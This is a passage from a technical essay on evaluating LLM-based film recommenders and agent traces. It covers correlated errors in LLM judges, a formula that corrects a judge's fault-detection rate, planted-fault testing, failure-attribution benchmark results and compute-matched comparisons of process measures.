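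Shared errors are worst when the judge resembles the system it is judging. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that judges built from rerankers rated their own reranker highest, followed by others from the same family. If the film service's reranker and its judge both misclassify *Memento* as a comedy, the judge will approve the error. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises against evaluating a system with a procedure that may be part of that system.

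Some of a judge's errors can be corrected afterwards. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that the rate at which a judge misses faults should correct the reported quality, not just appear beside it. If a judge flags a share s of faulty traces, a share f of fault-free ones and a share x of all traces, the estimated fault rate is

(x − f) / (s − f).

For example, if s is 0.80, f is 0.05 and x is 0.11, the corrected estimate is 8%. If s and f are equal, as they were for the judge that could not see the hidden faults, the formula divides by zero and the verdicts contain no information about the fault rate. The correction also requires s and f to be measured on traces like those in the live service, and traces with planted faults may differ from these.

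### How to validate a process measure

One test of a process measure is whether it predicts failures on perturbations that nobody used to develop it. A tester could set the warning threshold on paraphrases and shuffled candidates, then apply it to missing descriptions and mid-conversation corrections. If 30 of 100 requests flagged for an incomplete stored constraint later lead to a recommendation that breaks the constraint, compared with 5 of 100 unflagged requests, the measure has predictive value. It should also predict failures better than simpler measures do, such as the distance between two lists, and the tester should repeat the comparison on every model the service uses.

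A measure meant to locate faults needs to be tested on planted ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labelling the decisive step in a natural failure is expensive and often ambiguous, whereas the tester knows where a planted fault is. Each planted fault needs a matching fault-free run. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that a judge may rate a longer trace higher even when the extra steps add nothing, so the test also needs harmless variations.

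Locating faults remains difficult. *FALAT* (2026) identified the decisive step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated traces and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones on Who&When, the benchmark of failed agent runs. Both rates are well above the 14% that Shah reported, but still below half. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 50.0% in naming the step. Incomplete records may account for some of the errors. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark where full traces, which include the agents' inputs, improved results by up to 76.5% over partial ones.

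The most demanding test of a process measure is whether it leads to better decisions than accuracy scores alone with the same amount of computation. Chen and Li's augmented selector used 20 prompts per request and the basic one 14, so even a small gain would have needed a further check. When they replaced the six stability prompts with the six reading prompts, NDCG changed by −0.0028, with an interval that includes zero. A film service might make a fair comparison by testing six diagnostic calls against six more shuffles of the candidates, averaged into the final ranking.

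A similar comparison could test whether process measures help people repair a recommender. Two teams could receive the same faulty recommender, computing budget and working time, but only one would see process measures in addition to accuracy scores. The computing used to collect those measures would have to count against that team's budget. A third party would then test both repaired systems on new requests and count the remaining failures, including rare ones such as recommending nuts to someone with a nut allergy.
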